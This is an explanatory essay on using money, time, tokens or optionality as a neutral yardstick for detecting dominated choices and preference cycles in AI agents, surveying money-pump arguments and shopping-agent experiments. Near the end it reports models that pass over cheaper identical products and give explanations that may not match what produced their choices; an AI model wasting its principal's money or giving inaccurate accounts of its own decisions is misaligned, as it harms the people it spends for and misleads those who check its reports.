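# Which Resources Can Serve as a Neutral Yardstick for Detecting Dominated Choices in AI Agents

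## What a dominated choice is and what a yardstick must do

A dominated choice leaves the chooser worse off in some respect, and better off in none, than another available option would have. The idea comes from decision theory and game theory, where it describes the plainest kind of mistake, because one can see the waste without weighing one good against another. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to study AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task through many steps using software tools, and which now mostly run on large language models. The researchers hope to learn from an agent's behaviour alone whether its choices are consistent with one another.

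To detect a dominated choice, a tester needs a yardstick, a good whose needless loss counts as proof of such a choice. Money is the traditional yardstick, and time is another candidate. AI agents also use up tokens and compute. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually bill by it. Compute is the calculation that a model performs, and the token count roughly measures it. Another possible yardstick is optionality, the range of future outcomes that an agent can still reach. A yardstick is neutral if it works for agents with very different goals, so that the tester does not have to assume the goal under investigation. Most AI agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, who may own what the agent wastes.

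### Dominance and coherence

Suppose a shopper buying a kettle cares only about its price and how fast it boils. One shop sells a model for £30 and another sells the same model for £25. The shopper knows both prices but pays £30. The £25 kettle weakly dominates the £30 one because it is at least as good in every respect the shopper cares about and better in at least one. A £25 kettle that also boiled faster would strictly dominate it, because it would be better in every respect. In symbols, let x_i be how well option x does in respect i. Then y weakly dominates x when y_i ≥ x_i for every i and y_i > x_i for at least one, and strictly dominates x when y_i > x_i for every i. Weak dominance is enough to make a choice dominated.

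The same scheme covers choices under uncertainty if each way things might turn out counts as a respect. A kettle with a free guarantee weakly dominates the same kettle without one, since the buyer is equally well off if the kettle lasts and better off if it breaks.

The definition also covers a whole plan of choices, which decision theorists call a strategy. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) defines a strategy as dominated by another if it does worse on at least one thing that matters to the agent and better on none. A familiar example is the money pump, in which an agent makes a series of trades, each acceptable to it, and ends up where it began but with less money.

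Coherence is a property of many choices taken together. In the modest sense, choices are coherent if one stable ranking of outcomes explains them all. A shopper who picks steel over glass, glass over plastic and plastic over steel has no such ranking. In the stronger sense, the choices must maximise expected utility, which means that each outcome can be assigned a number so that the agent always picks an option with the highest probability-weighted average. The Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, as Thornley sets it out, says that an agent's preferences can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, between any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third one leaves their order unchanged.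 Continuity requires that a small enough probability of any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) summarises the argument that an entity whose preferences break these axioms is liable to lose things it values. Whether losing money proves incoherence is disputed, but incoherence and loss are distinct. A shopper who overpays for every kettle is coherent if they like parting with money. A shopper who swaps a steel kettle for a glass one, glass for plastic, and plastic for steel again, all free of charge, is incoherent but has lost nothing. Language models can also satisfy dominance while choosing inconsistently. In the tests of *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models uniformly respected stochastic dominance, a version of dominance for gambles. Yet adding a third option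 that was strictly worse than one already on the menu changed their relative odds of choosing each of the original two, which breaks a standard condition of consistent choice.

### Why an observer has to name a good

An observer who sees the £30 purchase but doesn't know the shopper's goals can't tell whether it was a dominated choice. Dominance depends only on what the agent cares about. The shopper may be a friend of the more expensive shop's owner, or may want to get rid of the cash.

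Economists have an exact version of the problem. In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) ask when some utility function explains a record of what a consumer bought and at which prices, in the sense that each basket bought scores at least as high as every other affordable one. Without further restrictions, one always does, because a constant function gives every basket the same score. Some records can no longer be explained once we add the assumption that more is better.

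Suppose that in week one tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and a shopper buys one tea and two coffees for £5. In week two the prices swap, and the shopper buys two teas and one coffee, again for £5. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £4. These choices are no mistake if the shopper doesn't care about having tea or coffee. But a shopper who wants more of both could have swapped the two baskets and spent the spare £1 each week on the cheaper drink, getting four packets of each instead of three for the same £10.

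Afriat's theorem of 1967 makes this general. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any other that would have cost no more, and the preference is strict if the other would have cost less. According to the theorem, a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function can explain a record of purchases exactly when the record contains no cycle of these preferences that includes a strict one. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that the same result holds under a weaker assumption, that near every basket there is another the consumer would like better. The test still depends on that assumption.

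Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that one cannot tell whether a pattern of choice is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as objectives, values or norms.

The observer also does not know how competently the agent pursues its goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split behaviour into a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The £30 purchase could come from a shopper with no goals whose planner buys the expensive kettle regardless, a spendthrift who chose well, or a thrifty shopper who chose as badly as possible. Preferring simple explanations does not settle which is right, because for any reasonable account of an agent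 there is another of similar complexity with the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what humans want, but they model the human as a formal rule for choosing actions, so their argument also applies to machines. To infer an agent's goals, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

"More money is better" is an assumption of this kind. A tester has to make some such assumption, but can state it openly so that readers who doubt that a language model wants profit can see which premise to dispute. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) does this in an experiment where models could accept or decline contracts. It counts their decisions as rational if they followed a steady threshold and maximised an expected utility that rises with profit, given the model's own estimates of success. By that standard,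 the models were approximately rational.

### What makes money a measuring stick

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that money can serve as a yardstick because it has two properties. More of it is better, other things equal, and amounts add across decisions, so $1 paid in one trade and $1 paid in another make $2. A ruler works similarly, in that larger numbers mean greater distances and distances along a line add.

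Such a measure makes it possible to test the claim that an agent maximises something. Suppose an agent pays $1 for each of three changes of pizza topping and ends with the topping it started with. Then either no utility function over toppings explains its trades, or more money is not always better for it. Some other utility function still fits, perhaps one over the history of the swaps, but the agent no longer fits the description the tester set out to check. Wentworth defended the use of money by arguing that resources like money and energy help with a very wide variety of goals, so an agent that throws them away will rarely be effective at any of them. He called this an intuitive argument, not a mathematical one, and left open how to recognise such a resource in an unfamiliar world.

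Readers who replied to Wentworth objected that the second property asks for too much. A tester can detect a dominated choice as long as the agent never prefers less money to more and would rather have kept the sum it lost. The tester compares two end states with the same topping, one with $3 more than the other, and only needs to know which is better. This works even if the third dollar is worth far less to the agent than the first. Measuring the size of a mistake, or saying that one agent wastes twice as much as another, does require units that add up.

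*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures size in this way. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it, and a forecaster whose probabilities contradict one another is open to one. The experimenters asked the model GPT-OSS-120B 14 questions about each of 100 stock-days and computed the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. The mean profit was 0.002067 per unit staked, or about 0.2%, and it reached at least 1% on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding in the model's answers could account for at most 0.00005, so the contradictions were real, though small on average. Dividing by the stake matters because doubling every bet would double the raw profit.

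### Dominance over several goods

A tester does not have to rely on a single good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, gave the standard example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay for the explainer site Arbital. In it, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards | Apples per orange |
|---|---|---|---|
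| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, but she would have kept 8 apples and 1 orange if she had refused every trade. Her strategy is therefore dominated if apples have any positive value to her, however she values them against oranges. The last column shows that she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and at three. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges makes all three trades worthwhile. Yudkowsky extends the point to any number of fruits. Either some set of relative values explains the trades, or Alice could have rearranged them to end with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

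The verdict depends on Alice not having gained any of either fruit. If she had finished with 5 apples and 2 oranges, a tester would need to know her exchange rate between them to call it a loss. The same problem arises whenever someone scores an agent on several resources at once.

Yudkowsky also concedes in a note that his money pump assumes an agent that prefers more money to less. He suggests that readers who reject this premise let the lost penny stand for the time the trades took, since an effective agent can usually turn time into something else it wants. The argument then still assumes that the agent prefers more time to less.

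### Six conditions for a yardstick

Experimental economists faced this problem earlier with human subjects. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, based the experimental method on a precept of nonsatiation, which says that an autonomous person given a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in the amount of the reward always takes the larger one. He noted that this can fail in experiments because people find deciding and trading laborious, may value an outcome for its own sake, and care what others earn. Experimenters therefore often pay a small commission on each trade and keep each subject's rewards private. Combining Smith's precepts with Wentworth's two properties, and allowing for the differences between AI agents and paid volunteers, gives a checklist of six conditions.

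The first requirement is *desirability*, meaning that more of the resource must be at least as good for the agent, other things equal. A resource meets this easily if the agent can leave any surplus unused, but a verdict of dominance also requires that the lost amount was worth something to the agent. Tokens spent may not meet the requirement. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 coding problems. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, so a tester would be wrong to count every extra token as a gain.

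*Visibility* means that the agent can see the amount of the resource. Thornley notes that if an agent does not know in advance which trades it will face, pursuing a dominated strategy need not mean its preferences are defective, because ignorance explains the loss. Time is not visible to many models. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), a model observes tokens and not elapsed time, so it can lose an hour without any sign of the loss. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents keep failing even with timestamps, so a clock may not fix this.

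A tester can learn nothing about an agent's preferences from a loss the agent could not have prevented. A yardstick must therefore meet the condition of *control*, which means that the agent's choices determine how much of the resource is spent. In the *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) experiments, cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token spending by 29.7 per cent, so spending depends partly on how the task is written. It also depends partly on chance. Bai and colleagues found that, across four runs on the same problem, the highest token use was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times the lowest.

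*Ownership* requires that the loss fall on the party the test is about. One of Wentworth's readers remarked that more resources help an agent only while it controls them, and do harm when an enemy controls them. With AI agents, the problem is usually milder, in that the loss falls on the principal instead of the agent. Bai and colleagues point out that users pay for tokens even when the task fails, so a wasteful agent may lose nothing itself. Such waste can still show that the agent serves its principal badly, but this is different from showing that the agent's own preferences are incoherent.

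The kettle example assumed that the two kettles differed only in price. *Separability* is the condition that a change in the amount of a resource neither alters nor signals anything else of value. Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates it in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with the example of renting a flat. A tenant who prefers low rent prefers the cheaper of two flats with the same size and location, but not always the cheaper of two flats that differ in those respects. The tenant may also be unhappy to learn that a flat is very large, because its size suggests a high rent and a bad location. Similarly, if the low price of the £25 kettle makes the shopper suspect that it is counterfeit, paying £30 for the other kettle wastes nothing.

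The last condition, *additivity*, is that amounts from separate decisions must sum to a meaningful total. It matters only to a tester who wants to measure the size of a loss. Clock time can fail this condition, since two agents that each waste an hour at the same time may delay the finished job by one hour, not two. Even when the amounts add up, the total's value to the agent may not equal the sum of their separate values. Schwarz presents Gérard Debreu's theorem that, with three or more goods, a bundle's value is the sum of separate values for its goods exactly when the agent's ranking of bundles that differ in some goods never depends on the goods they share. The theorem applies only to preferences that are complete and transitive, two of the properties that a tester of coherence wants to check.

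## Paying to go in a circle: what the lost money proves

The best-known money pump in writing about AI involves pizza and comes from the same Arbital essay as Alice's fruit trades. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Just before a mushroom slice arrives, the seller offers pineapple instead for one cent, and the diner pays. The seller then offers to replace the pineapple with onion, and then the onion with mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner ends up with the original mushroom slice and one cent less, but could have kept both the slice and the cent by refusing every offer.

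No set of scores can describe these tastes, because onion would have to score above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion. A diner with any of the six possible strict rankings of the toppings would never pay to go in a circle, and the argument doesn't favour one ranking over another. Only the first of the three swaps cost anything, but that is enough to rule out indifference, since a diner who was indifferent among the toppings might accept the two free swaps but would not pay for the first. Similarly, in Afriat's theorem, a cycle of purchases shows that a shopper is inconsistent only if it includes a strict preference.

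The diner's cent goes to the seller, so a critic might ask why the loss matters. Yudkowsky therefore lets the cent stand for lost time, which nobody else gains. He credits Steve Omohundro, another writer on AI risk, with a version about travel. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis. Both versions work only if the agent wants more of what it loses.

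### What counts as a loss

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes this requirement part of the definition of a loss. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a professor can choose among three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The professor prefers assistant to full because it pays much more, but prefers associate to assistant and full to associate because each step up brings more prestige for slightly less pay. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor is back on the original contract and $60 poorer.

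The loss need not be in dollars. Gustafsson calls an option a *souring* of another if it is the same except that it is certainly worse in some way the agent cares about. The first contract minus $60 is a souring of the first contract only because the professor cares about money. Gustafsson adds in a footnote that someone who doesn't prefer having more money can lose it freely without being irrational.

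An agent might try to avoid every money pump by never paying for anything. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y also prefers some souring of X, such as X minus a small payment, to Y. But a diner who values the change to pineapple at half a cent will refuse to pay a whole cent, so a tester whose smallest price is too high will miss real preference cycles.

Gustafsson's central principle is that it is irrational to *knowingly* pay for something one could have kept for free. The pizza trades don't meet this condition, because the diner doesn't know what offers are coming. A diner who knew could reason backwards from the last offer, where they would swap onion for mushroom. Accepting the onion would therefore mean ending with mushroom, and they prefer pineapple to mushroom, so they would refuse the onion. That makes the first offer a choice to get pineapple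 for a cent, which they want, so they pay, keep the pineapple and turn down the rest. Their preferences are still circular, but the tester sees an ordinary purchase.

Gustafsson presents another pump, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, that works even on this diner. In pizza terms, the seller announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the sale. The diner can first pay a cent to keep the mushroom slice. If they refuse, they can swap it for onion for free, and if they refuse that too, they can swap it for pineapple for free. The diner would accept the third offer, so the second is a choice between onion and pineapple, and they would take the onion. The first offer is therefore a choice between getting onion for free and paying a cent to keep the mushroom. They prefer the mushroom even at that price, so they pay for a slice they could have kept by refusing all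 three offers.

A tester who uses this version must describe all three offers to the agent beforehand, and the evidence will be a single pointless payment, without a visible circle of trades. The size of the payment makes no difference to Gustafsson, who treats the exploitation itself as the sign of irrationality. Repeating the offers would let the seller take more than $1,000,000.

### The objection from whole histories

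Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument using a creature that just twitches on the ground. Suppose a utility function gives 1 if the creature does exactly what it actually does after each possible history of the world, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximises this function perfectly. A similar function can be built for the diner, who may want the history in which they pay a cent and make those three swaps in that order. Because such a function exists for any behaviour, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility does not help predict what it will do.

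Some preferences over histories are quite ordinary, even though the recipe looks like a trick. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris, so nobody thinks the airline has money-pumped them, even though they spent money and ended where they began.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, discusses the objection using Omohundro's example of an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. Under one of the two definitions of coherent behaviour that Ngo considers, the agent has preferences over *world-trajectories*, meaning complete histories of the universe. The trip is then no evidence of incoherence, because the agent may value histories in which it travels in a circle. No other set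 of choices could be evidence of incoherence under this definition either.

On the other definition, preferences are over *world-states*, snapshots of the universe at an instant. Paying $150 to return to the same state then looks incoherent, if the agent could have stayed there. But Ngo points out that no theorem requires an agent to care only about snapshots, and people often don't. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot is enough to tell whether they succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have vanished.

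Ngo's last problem, which affects the tester most directly, is that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. They are slightly older and remember the trip. If every difference can matter, each choice is between new outcomes, and no series of choices ever returns to its starting point. People usually ignore such details. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, even though only the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But Ngo finds nothing in the requirements of coherence that forbids an agent from caring enormously about a difference like that. The essay therefore recommends replacing formal coherence, as a predictor of real behaviour, with the openly subjective idea of goal-directedness.

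In a later note, Ngo doubted that the two definitions were useful but stood by the essay's broad argument. The problem of exact return remains under any definition of coherence, because anyone who says that an agent ended where it began has to decide which differences to ignore.

Under Gustafsson's rule, two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. He argues that a diner may not treat "mushroom" and "mushroom when I could have kept the cent" as different, because by the time of the last swap the cent is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that the rule goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision, because it restricts what an agent may care about. The rule may well be right about rationality, but a tester can't use it to find out what a particular AI agent actually cares about.

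### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth's argument for a measuring stick is also a reply to Shah. Some utility function always fits an agent's behavior, but a tester who specifies toppings as the outcomes and money as the resource makes a narrower claim that the agent's trades can contradict.

The contradiction takes a few lines to derive. Let U(t, m) be the value to the agent of having topping t and m cents. If the agent has such a function and acts on it, the three swaps imply:

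- U(pineapple, m − 1) ≥ U(mushroom, m), because the agent paid a cent for pineapple
- U(onion, m − 1) ≥ U(pineapple, m − 1), because it accepted the onion
- U(mushroom, m − 1) ≥ U(onion, m − 1), because it accepted the mushroom

Together these give U(mushroom, m − 1) ≥ U(mushroom, m), so the agent would have to value the mushroom slice with a cent less at least as much as the same slice with the cent. So either it has no utility function over toppings and money, or more money is not better for it when the topping is the same. The derivation holds if, at each step, the agent expected no further offers. It also holds if the agent foresaw all three offers, since it then chose to end up with the same slice and a cent less over keeping both. But if the agent paid in the hope of a better offer, bad luck could explain its loss.

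Shah's function avoids the contradiction because its value depends on the entire past, not just on t and m. The lost cent shows that the two assumptions can't both be true of this agent, but not which one is false.

A tester can also offer the agent the same slice with and without the cent. If the agent reliably takes the cent, the tester has directly observed that it prefers more money, and can attribute the inconsistency to its preferences among toppings. For the traveller, the tester could offer a choice between staying in San Francisco and taking the whole round trip for $150. An agent that enjoys travelling might buy the trip, but one that cares only about its location and its money would refuse, even if its preferences among the cities are circular. A refusal would rule out the explanation that the agent paid for the earlier trips just because it enjoys travelling, although someone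 could still invent another explanation that makes both results coherent.

Wentworth chose money because it is useful for so many goals. This reasoning appeals to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means. Wentworth is interested in systems that steer part of the world into a small range of states, not in trivial maximisers such as a rock described as maximising its success at being a rock. The argument gives us reason to presume that capable agents want money, but it doesn't establish that any particular agent does. It also depends on the agent being able to use the money later, since money that can never buy anything serves no further goal.

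Wentworth leaves open how to recognise a resource without already knowing what the agents are. He imagines receiving a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics and asks what program could pick out its resources. Defining resources as the things agents want more of would be circular, because Wentworth wants to use resources to identify the agents. Resources can be hard to identify even in familiar cases. One of his readers described a person who has no money, materials or contacts, but who understands the world so well that they are very likely to succeed at their next project. It is unclear whether that understanding is itself a resource or just something the person will exchange for resources later. Formal results on power and options suggest one approach, based on the range of outcomes an agent can still reach. Testers of present-day AI agents can avoid the general problem by picking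 a familiar good, but they then have to argue that the agent they are testing wants it.

### A loss to whom?

Thornley's definition of a dominated strategy refers only to what the agent cares about, so the tester can't count the missing cent as a loss just because the tester would have wanted it. This standard is hard to apply when the agent's own attitudes conflict, as they must in a money pump.

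Suppose a trader treats an apple as worth exactly $1 in some trades and exactly $2 in others. They will sell an apple for $1, then buy it back for $2. After one round they have the same apple and a dollar less, though they considered every trade fair. If they compare the start and the end directly, they may say that the end is worse. If they follow the trades, the two are equally good. It is unclear why the first judgment should overrule the second. The lost dollar is plainly bad to someone with a settled ranking of outcomes, but this trader has none. Grace assumes for the sake of argument that incoherent creatures have reason to reform, but doubts in a footnote that a genuinely incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards.

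This is a serious objection to the claim that money pumps give incoherent agents a reason to change, but a weaker objection to using money pumps as a test. Gustafsson's principle applies only to agents that prefer an option to its souring, which is a single comparison, not a complete ranking. The tester can observe that preference by offering the trader a choice between an apple with a dollar and the same apple without it. If the trader takes the dollar when asked directly but gives it up when trading in a circle, no utility function over apples and dollars fits both choices, whether or not the trader minds.

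A record with no losses is weaker evidence than it seems. Thornley shows this with incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a seller adds a dollar to the egg. They aren't indifferent, because if they were, the extra dollar would have decided their choice. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Such a person could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off without ever choosing something they liked less than the alternative.

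Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. The agent has given up the egg and the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, and never requires it to act against a preference, so long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Yet no utility function represents the agent's preferences.

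Gustafsson considers a similar policy and asks what would be irrational about breaking it. At the last choice the agent has no preference between the album and the egg, and its earlier plan gives it no new reason to favour either. This objection may defeat the policy as an account of rationality, but an agent that follows the policy will still lose nothing, whether or not it has good reason to follow it. A tester who finds no losses has therefore not shown that the agent maximises expected utility.

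In replying to Shah, Grace raises a further difficulty for testers. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can describe its behaviour in a way that makes it look coherent. Grace imagines an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access and can't attend the classes. An observer might suppose that the program prefers gym fees with a larger sum of prime factors. But if it actually wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is incoherent however well the prime-factor explanation fits.

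Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stay parked for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. To tell the cars apart, a tester would need evidence about the occupants or more time to watch. Grace's reply to Shah therefore restores the difference between coherent and incoherent agents but makes it harder to observe.

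### Measurement and prediction

Much of the disagreement comes from using the money pump for two purposes. Yudkowsky and Omohundro wanted to predict what advanced AI would be like, while a tester wants to describe how a particular agent chooses among particular things.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects all three premises of the predictive argument. The first is that breaking any axiom of expected utility exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. Bales finds no such loss for the continuity axiom. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk or any smaller one. That is odd, but the agent gets a little safety each time it pays.

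The second premise is that advanced AI will avoid guaranteed losses. Bales replies that an agent open to a pump loses nothing unless someone operates it, and that person would have to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to trade. Coherence also doesn't protect against fraud or threats. Company boards face fierce competition and still often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Perfect consistency would also take computation and development effort that could go into other abilities. Bales still expects development to make AI systems less exploitable, especially in situations they meet often, but not to eliminate exploitable behaviour entirely.

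The last premise is that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help predict what it does. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent can still be maximising expected utility if it first values a banana above an apple, then a carrot above a banana, then an apple above a carrot. Bales argues that we can't learn anything from the theory until we restrict which utility functions the AI might have. That requires substantial knowledge of its goals, and we have little for systems that don't yet exist.

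Shah, Ngo and Bales therefore have the stronger argument about prediction. Grace is right that coherence could make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out, but estimating how much more likely still requires knowing what the system cares about. In measurement, by contrast, the tester can state the restriction as an assumption. Wentworth's choice of toppings and money is a restriction of the kind Bales asks for. It has to be reasonable for the agent under test, and the result holds only relative to it, but it doesn't have to be true of every future AI. Ngo's problem of exact return also becomes manageable, because the tester can list the differences they mean to ignore and readers can object to the list.

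Economists already use money pumps in this way. The Money Pump Index is the share of a consumer's spending that a trader could extract from a cycle. For example, the shopper who bought too much of the more expensive drink spent £5 in each of two weeks when the other week's basket would have cost £4, so they treated the basket they chose as worth at least £1 more than the other. A trader who charged them £1 for each swap would gain £2 on £10 of spending, so the index is 20 per cent. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) shows how to estimate the index for large sets of purchases.

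Kader applies the method to supermarket records from 396 households whose purchases contain such cycles. The index describes their inconsistency even if no trader ever exploits it. Bales observes that an agent loses nothing to hypothetical exploitation, which is a reason to expect such households to keep buying as they do, but not a reason to distrust the index.

The index still depends on the assumption that the shopper wants more of what they buy, and the tester has to decide how to combine cycles. With 25 purchases there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, so Kader estimates the average from random samples. In a worked example with three purchases, the cycles have indices of 25, 20 and 12.5 per cent, with a mean of about 19. A tester comparing two agents would need to choose between the mean and the maximum beforehand, because one agent might have the higher maximum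 and the other the higher mean.

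## Money spent for someone else: shopping agents and the cheaper identical product

Unlike the households in Kader's supermarket records, a shopping agent spends someone else's money. Researchers had already begun to study what such agents choose when OpenAI announced in September 2025 that people could buy products inside ChatGPT. In the simplest test, which needs no cycle of trades, the tester offers several copies of one product, lowers the price of one and checks whether the agent buys it. A thrifty shopper, for example, would buy a kettle at £25 rather than the same kettle at £30.

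### Eight listings and one discount

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). The agent, which runs on a model that can read images, searches the shop for a product, takes a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four, and puts one in the basket. The shop has no separate product pages, so the screenshot contains everything the agent needs. The prompt describes a customer with no particular requirements and doesn't mention price. The agent has to judge what would suit "a typical person". The products range from toothpaste to washing machines.

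In the main price tests, the eight listings were identical except that one cost 1, 5 or 10 per cent less than the rest. Buying any other listing counted as a failure, so an agent choosing at random would fail 87.5 per cent of the time. In a companion test, the prices were equal and one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher. The paper first appeared in August 2025 and tested models from the previous fifteen months.

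| Model | General release | Failures, 1% discount | Failures, 5% discount | Failures, 10% discount | Failures, rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
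| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each company's newer models missed the 1 per cent discount less often than its older ones. GPT-4.1 still missed it in about 9 per cent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in nearly two-thirds.

The number of dominated choices can fall while the money wasted on them rises. Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the more expensive product about half as often at a 10 per cent discount as at 1 per cent, but each such choice wasted ten times as much, so its average loss rose from about 0.6 per cent of the standard price to about 3.3 per cent. GPT-4.1's average loss was about 0.1 per cent at either discount.

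### Why an agent might pay more

An agent may miss a discount for at least four reasons. It may overlook the lower price, favour a certain position on the page, take the low price as a sign that something is wrong with the product, or give no weight to how much of the buyer's money it spends.

The price tests rule out the extreme versions of two of these. Allouah and colleagues randomised the choice sets, so an agent that chose purely by position, or ignored price, would have failed about 87.5 per cent of the time at every discount. All seven models did better. Most also failed less as the discount grew, but this pattern would appear whether they overlooked a 1 per cent saving or saw it and thought it too small to matter.

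The rating test helps here because a higher rating costs the buyer nothing, so even an agent that was careless with the buyer's money would have a reason to pick the better-rated listing. GPT-4o missed the higher rating far more often than it missed any discount, so it probably overlooked or dismissed small differences in general. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always found the cheaper listing, so it could read small differences in a screenshot, yet it missed the higher rating 28.7 per cent of the time. Perhaps it gave little weight to a tenth of a star. Ratings would make a poor yardstick in any case, because a rating is only evidence about quality, not something the buyer gives up.

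Claude Sonnet 3.5 needs a different explanation. It failed only 4 per cent of the time when told to find the one product within a budget, so it could usually read prices. It also failed only 5 per cent of the time when all eight prices varied widely at random. Yet when seven listings shared a price and the eighth was 10 per cent cheaper, it passed over the cheaper one in almost a third of trials. One possible reading is that the shared price looks standard and the lower one looks odd. Some of the models' explanations for their failures fit this reading: they preferred the "most common price point", or put the lower price down to a display error or an outdated listing. In other cases a model treated all the listings as identical, or recognised the cheapest one and bought another without giving a reason. These explanations are only suggestive, because a model's account of its choice may not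 match what produced it.

Position is harder to assess. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues used eight *different* products, shuffled them, and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They estimated that moving a product from the bottom row to the top would let a seller raise its price, without losing sales, by 113 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 91 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 17 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. The bias persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so it doesn't come from reading images.

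When one of several otherwise identical products was discounted by 1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 missed the discount only 0.5 per cent of the time. The weights estimated from the different products imply a miss rate of about 87 per cent, barely better than chance, because they make a place in the top row worth a doubling of the price. An exchange rate between position and money that holds when products differ in many ways evidently does not hold when they differ only in price.

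Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price difference was needed to offset the advantage of being shown first. They showed models text descriptions of two identical products and raised the price of one, with each product coming first equally often. At equal prices the models nearly always chose the first. A price difference of 1 per cent cancelled that advantage for GPT-4o, and 1.2 per cent did so for a Claude Sonnet model. GPT-4o mini needed 14 per cent, and for Amazon's small Nova Micro even 80 per cent was not enough. So in the more price-sensitive models, position worked mostly as a tie-breaker.

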